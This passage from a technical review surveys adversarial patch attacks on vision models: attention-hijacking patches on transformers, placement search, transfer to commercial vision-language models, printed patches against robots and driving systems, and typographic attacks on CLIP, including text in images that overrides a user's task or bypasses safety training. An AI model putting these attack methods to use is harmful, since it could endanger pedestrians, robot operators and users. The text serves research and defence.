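Here d is the length of the lists. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) observed that the queries in a trained model often lie close together and away from the keys. A patch designed to have a key closer to the queries can therefore become the best match for nearly all of them. Most tiles then take their information mainly from the patch.

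Ordinary attacks make little use of this weakness because they follow the gradient of the model's output, and the part that passes through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the tiles' contents. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a second term to the attacker's objective that rewards a close match between the queries and the patch's key.

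The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner. The patch covers 0.5 percent of an image of the usual size and 0.17 percent of a 384 by 384 pixel image.

| Model | No patch | Ordinary objective | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
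| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The ordinary objective alone caused most of the damage, and the attention term added little for the DeiT models. The gap between DeiT-B and ViT-B again suggests an effect of training. Placing the patch in the corner also favours ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues found that patches fool convolutional networks most often near the centre, even when the object is in a corner, while DeiT is about equally vulnerable wherever the patch is placed.

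Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, a detector that passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. The patch covered less than 0.64 percent of the image. On one version of DETR, the ordinary objective reduced mean average precision from 54.4 to 31.8 percent. An objective that only redirected attention in the transformer's first layer, without using the detector's output, reduced it to 2.1 percent. The researchers ignored boxes that mostly overlapped the patch, so the detector was missing objects elsewhere. On a version with a smaller convolutional network, the attention objective reduced the score only from 53.0 to 29.5 percent.

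This is the best evidence that a patch can work by drawing attention to itself. It also shows that the effect doesn't require training with one label per image, since DETR learned to report many objects. The effect depends on whether information from one small region can reach the rest of the image. Gu and colleagues' tests of other architectures fit this explanation. Swin, which limits attention to local windows, was about as robust as convolutional networks. One optimised tile fooled Mixer, which uses tiles but has no attention, on 31.4 percent of images, about half the rate for DeiT-small.

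### Choosing the place

Brown and colleagues optimise the content of a patch and leave its place to chance. Wu and colleagues define a stronger opponent, the rectangular occlusion attack, who chooses both for each image. The attacker has a rectangle of fixed size, may put it anywhere, and may change the pixels inside it by up to ε:

maximise L(f(x'), y) over the place l and the content d

L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label y. With ε set to the full range of pixel values, the rectangle can contain any image. The attack is untargeted because a defender usually doesn't know which wrong answer an attacker wants. This objective also omits the averages in the patch objective, so the attacker can use a different rectangle for every image.

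Finding the most damaging combination of content and place would mean optimising the content separately at every position. A 50 by 50 pixel square has 30,625 possible positions, so 30 optimisation steps at each would take more than 900,000 steps per image. Wu and colleagues therefore choose the place first, using a plain grey rectangle. They can save more time by searching only the positions with the largest gradients. These shortcuts may miss the most damaging combination, because the best place for a grey rectangle isn't necessarily the best place for an optimised one. The measured damage is thus a lower bound on what the attack could do.

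*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) studies the placement of patches separately from their content. Its benchmark, PatchMap, takes ready-made patches from *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) and pastes them at every second pixel across and down the image. For each position, it records the class that an ordinary ResNet-50 predicts and its confidence.

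The table gives the share of correctly classified images on which two of these patches, designed to produce "plate" and "electric guitar", caused any wrong answer. "Worst place" counts an image if at least one position caused an error.

| Patch size | Share of image | Plate, random place | Plate, worst place | Guitar, random place | Guitar, worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 pixels | 5.0% | 39% | 84% | 32% | 94% |
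| 25 × 25 pixels | 1.2% | 19% | 79% | 19% | 82% |
| 10 × 10 pixels | 0.2% | – | 69% | – | 71% |

Kimhi and colleagues say the smallest patch covers 2 percent of the image, but it covers 100 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.2 percent. Position matters more for smaller patches. Choosing the worst position roughly doubled the error rate for the large plate patch and quadrupled it for the medium one.

It is less clear how much the content of the patches contributed. Shrinking a 50 by 50 patch to 10 by 10 merges every 25 pixels into one, which must remove much of the optimised detail. Some images may also be so close to being misclassified that almost any small mark in the right place would cause an error. Plain grey rectangles can make ResNet-50 misclassify images if a search chooses where to put them. PatchMap would need results for a plain square at the same positions to separate the effect of content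 from the effect of place.

The benchmark is also less complete than its label "spatially exhaustive" suggests. Its first release contains about 100 million predictions, while there are about 19 billion combinations of image, patch, size and position.

Kimhi and colleagues then tried to predict weak spots without querying the classifier. They used a separate model to mark which pixels belong to an object, and placed the patch where it covered as much of the object as possible. For the large plate patch, this raised the error rate on ResNet-50 from 39 percent under random placement to 46 percent, still far below the 84 percent for the worst place. Across five classifiers, the gain was between 3 and 7 points, less than the average of 8 that the paper reports. The most damaging positions were mostly on the object, though many other positions on the object did much less harm.

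### Random patches as a guide to optimised ones

Optimising a patch for every model takes a lot of computation. Testing with random patches could save that computation if it identified the models that withstand optimised ones. ImageNet-Patch allows a partial check of whether it does. Pintor and colleagues optimised ten patches, each for a different target class, on three classifiers together (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). They pasted these 50 by 50 pixel patches onto 5,000 ImageNet images with random shifts and rotations, and tested 127 models on the resulting images. They also tested patches with random content.

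Across models, accuracy with random patches was almost a linear function of accuracy on clean images, so testing with random patches adds little to an ordinary accuracy test. With optimised patches, the models were more widely scattered around the line. The table gives results for some of these models.

| Model | Used to make the patches | Clean images | With optimised patch | Target class reported |
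|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained against faint perturbations | No | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Best model trained on extra data | No | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and Inception v3 are almost equally accurate on clean images, so they should do about equally well with random patches. With the optimised patches, their accuracy ranged from 28.9 percent for ResNet-18, which the researchers had used to make the patches, to 46.9 percent. An attacker's access to a model can thus matter much more than the model's accuracy on clean images.

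Surviving random patches is therefore only a rough guide to surviving adversarial ones, and the benchmark probably makes it look like a better guide than it is. For 124 of the 127 models, the benchmark measures only resistance to patches made for other networks. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches for each model separately, DeiT-small lost the lead over ResNet-50 that it had under random corruption. Pintor and colleagues present their benchmark as a quick first check and recommend attacking the target model directly for a more accurate result.

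### Transfer between models

An attack transfers if it also works on a model that the attacker did not use to prepare it. In the ImageNet-Patch results, the patches' ability to cause errors transferred much better than their ability to produce the class the attacker wanted. The patches lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy by 22.8 points, but GoogLeNet predicted the target class on only 9.0 percent of images. The target class was among its five highest-scoring classes on 32.6 percent, so the patches often raised the target's score but not enough to make it the highest.

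Optimising a patch on several models at once adds a fourth average, over models, to the objective and favours patterns that all of the models respond to. Patterns that resemble the target class probably transfer best, because other networks have also learned to recognise that class. Karmon and colleagues noticed fur, eyes and other recognisable features in many of their universal patches. Patches optimised for a single image are less likely to resemble anything, and Gu and colleagues found that theirs hardly transferred between images or models.

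Patches transferred much better between the object detectors that Liu and colleagues tested. A patch made on YOLO, a detector that predicts boxes and labels in one step, reduced Faster R-CNN's mean average precision to 1.7 percent, and a patch made on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's to almost zero. But these patches also used impossible pixel values, which could disrupt many networks simply because they are so extreme.

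Recent work has also tested whether patches transfer between vision-language models. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a universal patch called Pandora's Box that transfers across several such models and tasks. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a patch made on one model worked well on three others but transferred less well to different sets of images, probably because the kinds of picture differed. Transfer between related models can be very strong. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch made on one robot model cut a related model's success rate in simulated tasks from 98.25 to 5.75 percent.

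Shared components may partly explain why patches transfer strongly between open vision-language models, since a patch that disrupts CLIP's image encoder could disrupt several models built on it. An attacker who has one of these models would then already have part of the target model.

Commercial models are a harder test because their developers keep the encoders private. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) presents a single perturbation intended to steer any image towards a chosen target. Its success rates on unseen images were higher than those of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percent on GPT-4o and 19.9 percent on Gemini 2.0. Newer models have since replaced both. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks transferred poorly because they relied on the last layer of the model used to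 prepare them, which made them fit that model too closely. Both papers study perturbations in general, so they are only indirect evidence about patches.

An attacker can also query the target model directly instead of relying on transfer. The attack in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's written answers. It divides an image into 49 squares, blanks out each one in turn and measures how much the answer changes. It then optimises the content of up to four of the most sensitive squares. In most experiments, pixel values could change by at most 16 steps out of 255, so the altered squares are closer to faint local perturbations than to opaque stickers.

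The study provides separate evidence on content and place. It scores each answer by its similarity in meaning to the attacker's chosen text, "Unknown", with 1 for a perfect match. When LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, wrote captions, the score was 0.479 without an attack, 0.703 with optimised squares in random places and 0.841 with them in the most sensitive places. Optimising the content therefore raised the score more than choosing the place did. Blanking squares without optimising them had little effect on another model, BLIP-2, whose answers kept a similarity of 0.928 to the originals.

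The average similarity scores on the commercial models GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 were 0.759 and 0.772. Ai and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful at 0.8, so the average answer fell slightly short of their threshold, but these averages don't measure how often the attack succeeded. The number of queries needed is also uncertain. The paper gives a total of 100 to 300 per image, but its stated settings use 200 trial changes in every optimisation step and allow up to 100 steps per square, which would require thousands of queries.

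## Adversarial patches in the physical world

An attacker who edits an image file can set every pixel exactly, but the printer, the lighting and the camera all change the colours of a printed patch. The patch may also appear small, tilted, blurred or half hidden in the camera's image. The attacker has to choose the pattern beforehand and usually can't adjust it later.

Two early demonstrations showed that adversarial patterns could work in the physical world. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that let wearers evade a face recognition system or pass as someone else. Wu and colleagues' digital eyeglass attack follows the same design. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign, even in video from a moving car. Both teams had full access to the models they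 attacked, and the sign classifier was a research network, not part of a commercial car.

### What changes between the file and the camera

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Attackers often add a penalty, the non-printability score, for colours that a printer would get wrong. A second penalty, total variation, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because fine detail tends to get lost in printing and blur. For a patch p with pixels at row i and column j, it is:

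TV(p) = Σ √[(p_{i+1,j} − p_{i,j})² + (p_{i,j+1} − p_{i,j})²]

Distance and angle determine how many pixels of the camera image the patch fills. For a flat patch of width W at distance Z, turned by an angle φ away from the camera, the width in the image is roughly:

w = f · W · cos φ / Z

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 20 centimetres wide appears 100 pixels wide at 2 metres and 20 pixels wide at 10 metres. If it is also turned 60 degrees away from the camera, its width falls to 10 pixels and most of the optimised detail is lost.

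A system that works on video can also wait until it gets the same result on several frames before it acts. If an attack succeeded on 75 percent of frames, and its success on each frame were independent of the others, it would succeed on five in a row only 24 percent of the time. But neighbouring frames look much alike, so an attack that works on one will often work on the next.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, provide evidence on which of these obstacles matters most. They optimised one round pattern to make video models misjudge what a person is doing or will do next, printed it, and filmed it on real objects as the objects and the camera moved. They also pasted the digital pattern into real recordings, following the recorded movement of the surface. The printed pattern worked about as well as the pasted one on V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. The pasted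 pattern turned 32.4 percent of correct predictions of the next action into wrong ones, and the printed pattern 32.1 percent. For recognising the current action, the rates were 25.8 percent for the pasted pattern and 28.2 percent for the printed one.

The pattern worked much better when Xia and colleagues optimised it along realistic paths of movement. It then succeeded on 41.1 percent of new videos, averaged over three models, compared with 6.6 percent when they optimised it at a fixed place in the middle of the image. A random texture succeeded on 5.4 percent. In simulated tests, changes in brightness had little effect on the optimised pattern, but strong blur weakened it.

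### One patch from many viewpoints

Studies often report that a patch works from the view for which it was made. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured what happens to the same patch from elsewhere. They describe each viewing condition θ by the camera's position, orientation and zoom, and set S(θ) to 1 if the attack succeeds there. The patch's operational envelope is the set of conditions under which it works:

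E = {θ : S(θ) = 1}

Mapping this set with real photographs would take a lot of work, so Yuan and Zhang build a 3D model of a real scene from ordinary photographs, attach the patch to an object in the model and render the result from any viewpoint. To check the renders, they printed patches and stuck them on seven real objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs of each object and rendered the 3D scene from the same camera positions. The patches were meant to make a vision transformer output a class chosen by the attacker, who had full access to the model.

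The table compares the success rates in the real photographs with two estimates. One of these, the flat overlay, is the common shortcut of warping the digital patch to fit the view and pasting it onto the picture.

| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | 3D render |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
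| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The patches succeeded in less than half of all the photographs, so testing each patch only from the view used to make it would overstate the effect by a factor of about two. In the worst condition, close up and at a steep angle, the patches had almost no effect. The average also depends on where the photographers stood. Success fell to between 20 and 25 percent beyond 3 metres, and a car has to read a stop sign from much farther away.

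Between 1 and 3 metres, the patches' success rate was highest at angles over 45 degrees, possibly because the photographs in different rows showed different objects.

Yuan and Zhang report that their renders agree with reality to 99.30 percent, compared with 93.54 percent for the overlay. These figures are based only on overall success rates, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The overlay understated success in six of the eight conditions and greatly overstated it in two. Beyond 3 metres, the renders overstate success by 15 to 17 points, so Yuan and Zhang restrict their main conclusions to shorter distances.

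They then rendered 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, each from 2,457 views. Patches meant to make the model predict a chosen class quickly stopped working as the camera moved away from the original view. Patches that only had to cause a mistake, or make a detector miss an object, worked from a wider range of views. Larger patches were stronger but failed at similar distances and angles. In the driving scenes, moving the camera one way often weakened the attack more than moving it the other way, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side.

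Averaging over random transformations, as in the patch objective, was the only common robustness technique that substantially widened the range of views from which patches worked. Nearly all the benefit came from changes in geometry such as rotation, scale and perspective. Training with only blur, noise and compression left success close to zero from most views. Penalising unprintable colours also made little difference, but these renders were never printed, so they could not have shown the penalty's main benefit.

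### Patches that disrupt robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Errors can build up because each wrong movement changes the next camera image. The robot also acts on the output directly, usually with nobody checking it.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICCV 2025) attacked OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms. At each step OpenVLA outputs seven values (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper), each chosen from 256 narrow bins. An attack that only makes the model choose a wrong bin may achieve little, because the neighbouring bin moves the arm almost identically.

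The researchers therefore designed an objective that pushes the arm as far from the correct movement as possible. For one of the seven values, let p_b be the probability of bin b and v_b its position on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack minimises:

(Σ_b p_b · v_b − v_far)²

Here v_far is the end of the scale farther from the correct value, so if the correct value is 0.3, the attack pulls the model's average output towards 1. A second objective turns the arm away from its intended direction, and a third forces chosen values to a target, such as zero movement along one axis.

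Wang and colleagues tested the patches on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks and 50 attempts per task. They placed the patch where it covered neither the robot nor the objects. OpenVLA failed 23.5 percent of the time without a patch and 28.3 percent with a patch of random noise. It failed every time with the patch that pushed all three position values to their extremes, and 89.7 percent of the time with the direction patch.

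An ordinary objective that only made the model choose wrong bins did almost as well, with a 99.5 percent failure rate. The new objective had a clearer advantage when the researchers made the patches using recordings of real robots, where its failure rate was 100 percent, compared with about 79 percent for the ordinary objective. The paper calls this condition "physical", but these tests also took place in simulation.

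They then ran 100 trials on a real arm with a fixed webcam, on tasks that involved grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The attack succeeded in just over 43 percent of them. The paper calls this figure both an attack success rate and a rise in failures. It describes the 100 percent in simulation the same way, and that was a total failure rate. The 43 percent is probably also a total, so the rise in failures on the real arm was probably smaller than 43 points. The arm moved erratically during successful attacks, which could injure someone nearby even if the patch wasn't designed to cause a particular movement.

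*When Robots Obey the Patch*, presented at CVPR in 2026, tested whether such patches work on models the attacker has never seen. Its method targets the model's internal image features instead of its final movements, on the theory that related models share many of these features. It also draws the attention of the instruction's words towards the patch. The table gives task success rates on LIBERO, so lower values mean a stronger attack. All patches were made using versions of OpenVLA and covered about 5 percent of the image.

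| Model tested | No patch | Patch from simulated data | Patch from real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task set | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, while π0 has a different design and training data. The patches lowered π0's success by only 6 to 8.5 points. On OpenVLA, a patch of random noise alone lowered success by nearly 5 points, so much of the effect on π0 may come from having any unfamiliar patch in view. The paper also describes repeated trials of three tasks on a real robot, all of which failed with the patch present. These trials are a qualitative demonstration, too limited to give a reliable failure rate.

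An attack prepared on π0 itself was much more effective. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised the surface pattern of a small ball against π0 and RDT, another robot model, using only the models' outputs. They placed the ball in the workspace of a real two-armed robot and tested five tasks. The average success rate fell from 60.2 to 28.4 percent for π0 and from 43.2 to 17.6 percent for RDT.

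The paper reports that success rates "dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%", but these numbers are the share of the simulated effect that remained on the real robot. It reports no test with a plain ball, which could also disturb a robot trained without a ball. In simulation, the attack was about half as strong when the adversarial ball was visible to only one of the robot's three cameras.

### Driving systems that answer in words

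Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to describe the road and recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the system recommend accelerating while a pedestrian crossed. In the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

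The attacker could see only the systems' answers. The table gives the share of frames with the unsafe recommendation and how often the system mentioned the pedestrian in the crossing scene.

| System | Unsafe, no patch (both scenes) | Unsafe at the crossing | Unsafe on the highway | Pedestrian mentioned, without → with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% → 21.2% |
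| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% → 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% → 48.2% |

The patches are effective even though they take up little of the image. When the car was 10 metres from the crossing, the patch spanned 5 to 7 percent of the image's width. Dolphins works on images of 336 by 336 pixels, so if it shrinks the whole camera view to that size, the patch is about 17 to 24 pixels wide.

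LeapVAD must have both mentioned a pedestrian and given unsafe advice in at least 16.6 percent of frames, because the shares of frames with each add up to 116.6 percent. This suggests that the patch can corrupt the decision even when the system has detected the person. However, the researchers counted mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian", so an answer that no pedestrian was present would also count.

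Fernandez and colleagues found that the unsafe advice lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, and concluded that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop the attack. The timing is doubtful because they report 8 to 12 frames per trial, while their setup allows only about seven. They sampled a frame every half second, and a car at 85 km/h covers the 80 metres from which the billboard is visible in about 3.4 seconds. They also compared the patch with no patch, but not with an ordinary advertisement of the same size.

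*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested whether a patch made for one of these systems works on the others. The success rate on other systems was 73 to 91 percent of the rate on the system the patch was made for. Transferred patches produced the unsafe answer in 64.7 to 79.4 percent of frames. An attacker might therefore not need to know which system a car uses.

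The paper suggests that OmniDrive's image encoder partly isolates it from the other two. But OmniDrive's vulnerability score was 0.810, almost the same as the 0.82 for Dolphins, the most vulnerable system. All the tests used one simulated town and a single camera. Fernandez and colleagues chose only camera-based systems to make the comparison fair, so the results provide little evidence about cars that check the camera against lidar or radar.

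### A car wrap and a shirt

Two public demonstrations in August and September 2026 used patterns against surveillance, one with a car wrap against licence-plate cameras and the other with a shirt against person detection. A demonstration can show that a system failed under the conditions of the day. Measuring a success rate requires counting successes over repeated attempts at different distances and angles, and comparing them with the same attempts using a plain wrap or an ordinary patterned shirt.

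Staying hidden throughout a video is also harder than hiding in a single frame. If a shirt makes a detector miss its wearer in 90 percent of frames, and the frames are independent, the wearer has only about a 4 percent chance of going unseen through 30 of them. Failures in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, which improves the wearer's chances, but a licence-plate reader may need only one clear frame. Cloth also folds as the wearer moves, and Yuan and Zhang tested only flat patches on rigid objects.

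### How dangerous are printed patches?

Those who consider patches a practical threat point out that a patch has to be made only once. Brown and colleagues noted in 2017 that attackers could share a finished patch for others to print. A small team can make one. The ball took about a week on a single high-end graphics processor. Fernandez and colleagues report that each driving patch took about 6,000 queries, although the total would be 30,000 if every trial were averaged over five altered views, as they describe. An attacker could make these queries in private on an open model.

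How well a patch works on other models depends on the target. The driving patches transferred well between three systems, but the robot patches barely affected π0. An attacker who knows which model a robot uses therefore has a large advantage over one who doesn't.

Patches work from only a narrow range of views. This is a strong objection to claims based on one photograph, but a weaker one when the attacker can predict the view. Cars pass a billboard along nearly the same path every time, and a factory robot's camera may never move. The results from Xia and colleagues suggest that designing a pattern for realistic movement recovers much of the effectiveness it would otherwise lose.

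Additional sensors are a better reason to doubt the danger. Lidar can still detect a pedestrian when a poster fools the camera, though this helps only if the system gives the lidar reading enough weight. Yuan and Zhang did not test complete driving systems with lidar or radar, and they list lighting, weather and motion blur as conditions still to be studied. Extra cameras reduced the danger less clearly, since the ball still did harm when only one camera could see it.

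There are also simpler ways to cause harm. In 2018, Justin Gilmer, a co-author of the 2017 patch paper, and other researchers argued that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. But anyone passing by would notice a missing sign and might report it. A patch suits an attacker who wants to remain undetected, because on a billboard it can look like an ordinary advertisement and stay in place for weeks. Covering a robot's camera is easier and more reliable for someone who only wants to stop it once.

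Researchers carried out all the attacks described here, and none of these studies documents a malicious use. That is some evidence that criminals have found easier methods, but it is weakened by the fact that a patch attack is harder to recognize than a break-in or a stolen password. The failure it causes can look like an ordinary mistake by the model, and an operator who doesn't keep the camera images would have little chance of telling the two apart.

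## Patches that carry text

In a typographic attack, someone adds a label, sticker or overlay with legible words to an image so that a model reports what the words say instead of what the picture shows. A text patch can be as simple as a sticky note and requires no computation, whereas making an optimised patch requires a model to work on and usually a lot of computation. Anyone looking at the image can read the text patch, and it doesn't need to cover any of the object, so all the visual evidence may still be there. The attack works only on models that have learned to read, such as CLIP.

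### Labelled objects in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units inside CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. They suspected that handwriting alone could therefore mislead the model, so they put wrong labels on household objects, which often changed its answer. In the best-known case, a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, called this a typographic attack and noted that, unlike an adversarial patch, it needs only pen and paper.

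The effect was measured on many images by digitally writing words at the same eight positions on each photograph. The table gives CLIP's probabilities for a photograph of a chihuahua with and without the word "pizza" on it.

| Class | Without text | With "pizza" written eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| French bulldog | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| Italian greyhound | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Pizza | under 2% | 83.7% |
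| Pretzel | under 2% | 2.0% |
| Broccoli | under 2% | 1.2% |

Because these are softmax probabilities, their ratios give the differences between the underlying scores. The "Chihuahua" score was at least 2.2 higher than the "pizza" score before the text was added and 4.0 lower afterwards, so the text changed the difference by more than 6. The three dogs in the table kept roughly the same proportions; for example, "Chihuahua" was 2.4 times as probable as "French bulldog" before and 3 times as probable afterwards. The text therefore seems to have mainly added evidence for pizza and left much of the evidence about the dog intact. However, "miniature pinscher" fell from second place to below the top nine, so not every dog class kept its proportion.

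The labels "pretzel" and "broccoli" also overtook most of the dog labels, although neither word was in the image. CLIP evidently responded to the meaning of the word in the image as well as its spelling. Other attacks exploited this by using text other than the target class's name. The table gives results on 1,000 ImageNet images for a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features.

| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
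|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time and changed about 7 percent of the pixels. Goh and colleagues consider this competitive with the 2017 adversarial patch, but the models differ, and the words appeared in eight places rather than the patch's one. They also searched for words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably succeed less often.

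### Wrong answers, irrelevant words and instructions

Text in an image can name a wrong answer, have nothing to do with the question, or tell the model to do something. The attacks above name a wrong answer. A classifier has a list of classes instead of a question, so the word "pizza" affects its answer only if the list includes pizza or something related to it.

Irrelevant text does much less harm than misleading text. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) replaced the misleading text in 1,810 image-question pairs, separately varying whether the new text was relevant to the question and whether it fitted the picture. Relevance to the question mattered more. Compared with the original attack, text that was irrelevant to both raised accuracy by 8.4 points on one vision-language model and 6.0 on another, bringing it close to the accuracy on images without added text.

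A model may also treat a sentence in an image as an instruction. Vision-language models learn to follow written requests, and they don't always distinguish the user's request from text in the picture. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which text in an image replaced the user's task or bypassed a model's safety training. A model may recognise everything in the picture correctly and still do something the user didn't ask for, so tests of object recognition provide little evidence about this risk.

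### Handwritten notes beside everyday objects

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested text patches on a wide range of real objects. Nine people with nine different smartphones photographed objects in homes, shops and streets. They placed a sticky note next to each object with an unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on it, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The collection contains 1,162 images, with 660 object labels and 206 different words or phrases, including some that matter for driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

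The researchers then made two more versions of each photograph. For the clean version, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. For the digital version, they put the same words back in a computer font, matching the colour of the original ink. The clean version still contains a blank note, so comparing it with the others measures the effect of the words rather than the paper.

They tested 99 CLIP-type models. Each model chose between captions naming the object and captions naming the word on the note. Guessing would give 50 percent, so a lower score means the model chose the word more often than the object. They also asked 12 vision-language models which of the two the image depicted. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models. LAION-2B is a public collection of captioned images from the web, and SigLIP is a family of CLIP-like models trained with a different objective.

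| Model | Blank note | Handwritten | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (trained on LAION-2B) | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
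| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Across the 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with handwritten notes and 36 points with digital text. These averages understate the effect on good models, because the notes hardly affected some very weak ones. One group scored 72 to 77 percent with blank notes and about the same with handwriting, probably because these models had never learned to recognize written words. Among models with more than 90 percent accuracy on the clean images, the attack succeeded on about 31 percent of images with handwriting and 43 percent with digital text.

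Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a reliable substitute for handwriting in tests. For CLIP-type models, it gives more of an upper estimate of how often handwriting works. Digital text fooled the better models on 95 percent of the images where handwriting did, and on many others, perhaps because a computer font is easier to read. For the vision-language models, the average success rates were similar, at 28 percent for handwriting and 26 percent for digital text, but digital text succeeded on only 62 percent of the images where handwriting did. Digital text can therefore fairly estimate how often handwriting fools these models, but it poorly predicts whether a particular handwritten note will work.

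### Model size and image encoder

Larger CLIP-type models were no more resistant than smaller ones, and design and training mattered more than size. OpenAI's CLIP vision transformers averaged 43.6 percent accuracy on the handwritten notes, compared with 35.8 percent for its convolutional networks. Among models trained on the same data, SigLIP models averaged 75.8 percent and CLIP models 69.0 percent, although there were only two of each.

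Models with smaller tiles were generally more vulnerable. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the one with 32-pixel tiles scored 74.7 percent, while those with 14- or 16-pixel tiles scored between 61.9 and 70.9 percent. These models also differ in size and other respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tile size.

OpenCLIP, an open-source project, trained the same ViT-B/16 design on ten different datasets, and the models scored between 68.4 and 91.8 percent on the handwritten notes. The most resistant versions had trained on far fewer examples, about 1 billion compared with 34 billion for the LAION-2B version, so they may have learned less about reading text. That isn't the whole explanation, because another version trained on 1 billion examples scored only 71.2 percent. The images and captions in its dataset were selected using OpenAI's CLIP, which may have favoured pictures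 that contain their own captions as text.

For vision-language models, Westerhoff and colleagues attribute much of the vulnerability to the image encoder. All the LLaVA models in the table use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which does very badly on its own. Yet the version with 34 billion parameters scored about 27 points higher than the smaller two. The researchers credit the size of its language model, but the smaller versions also use a different language model, so size may not be the only cause. Llama 3.2 Vision is much larger still but did considerably worse.

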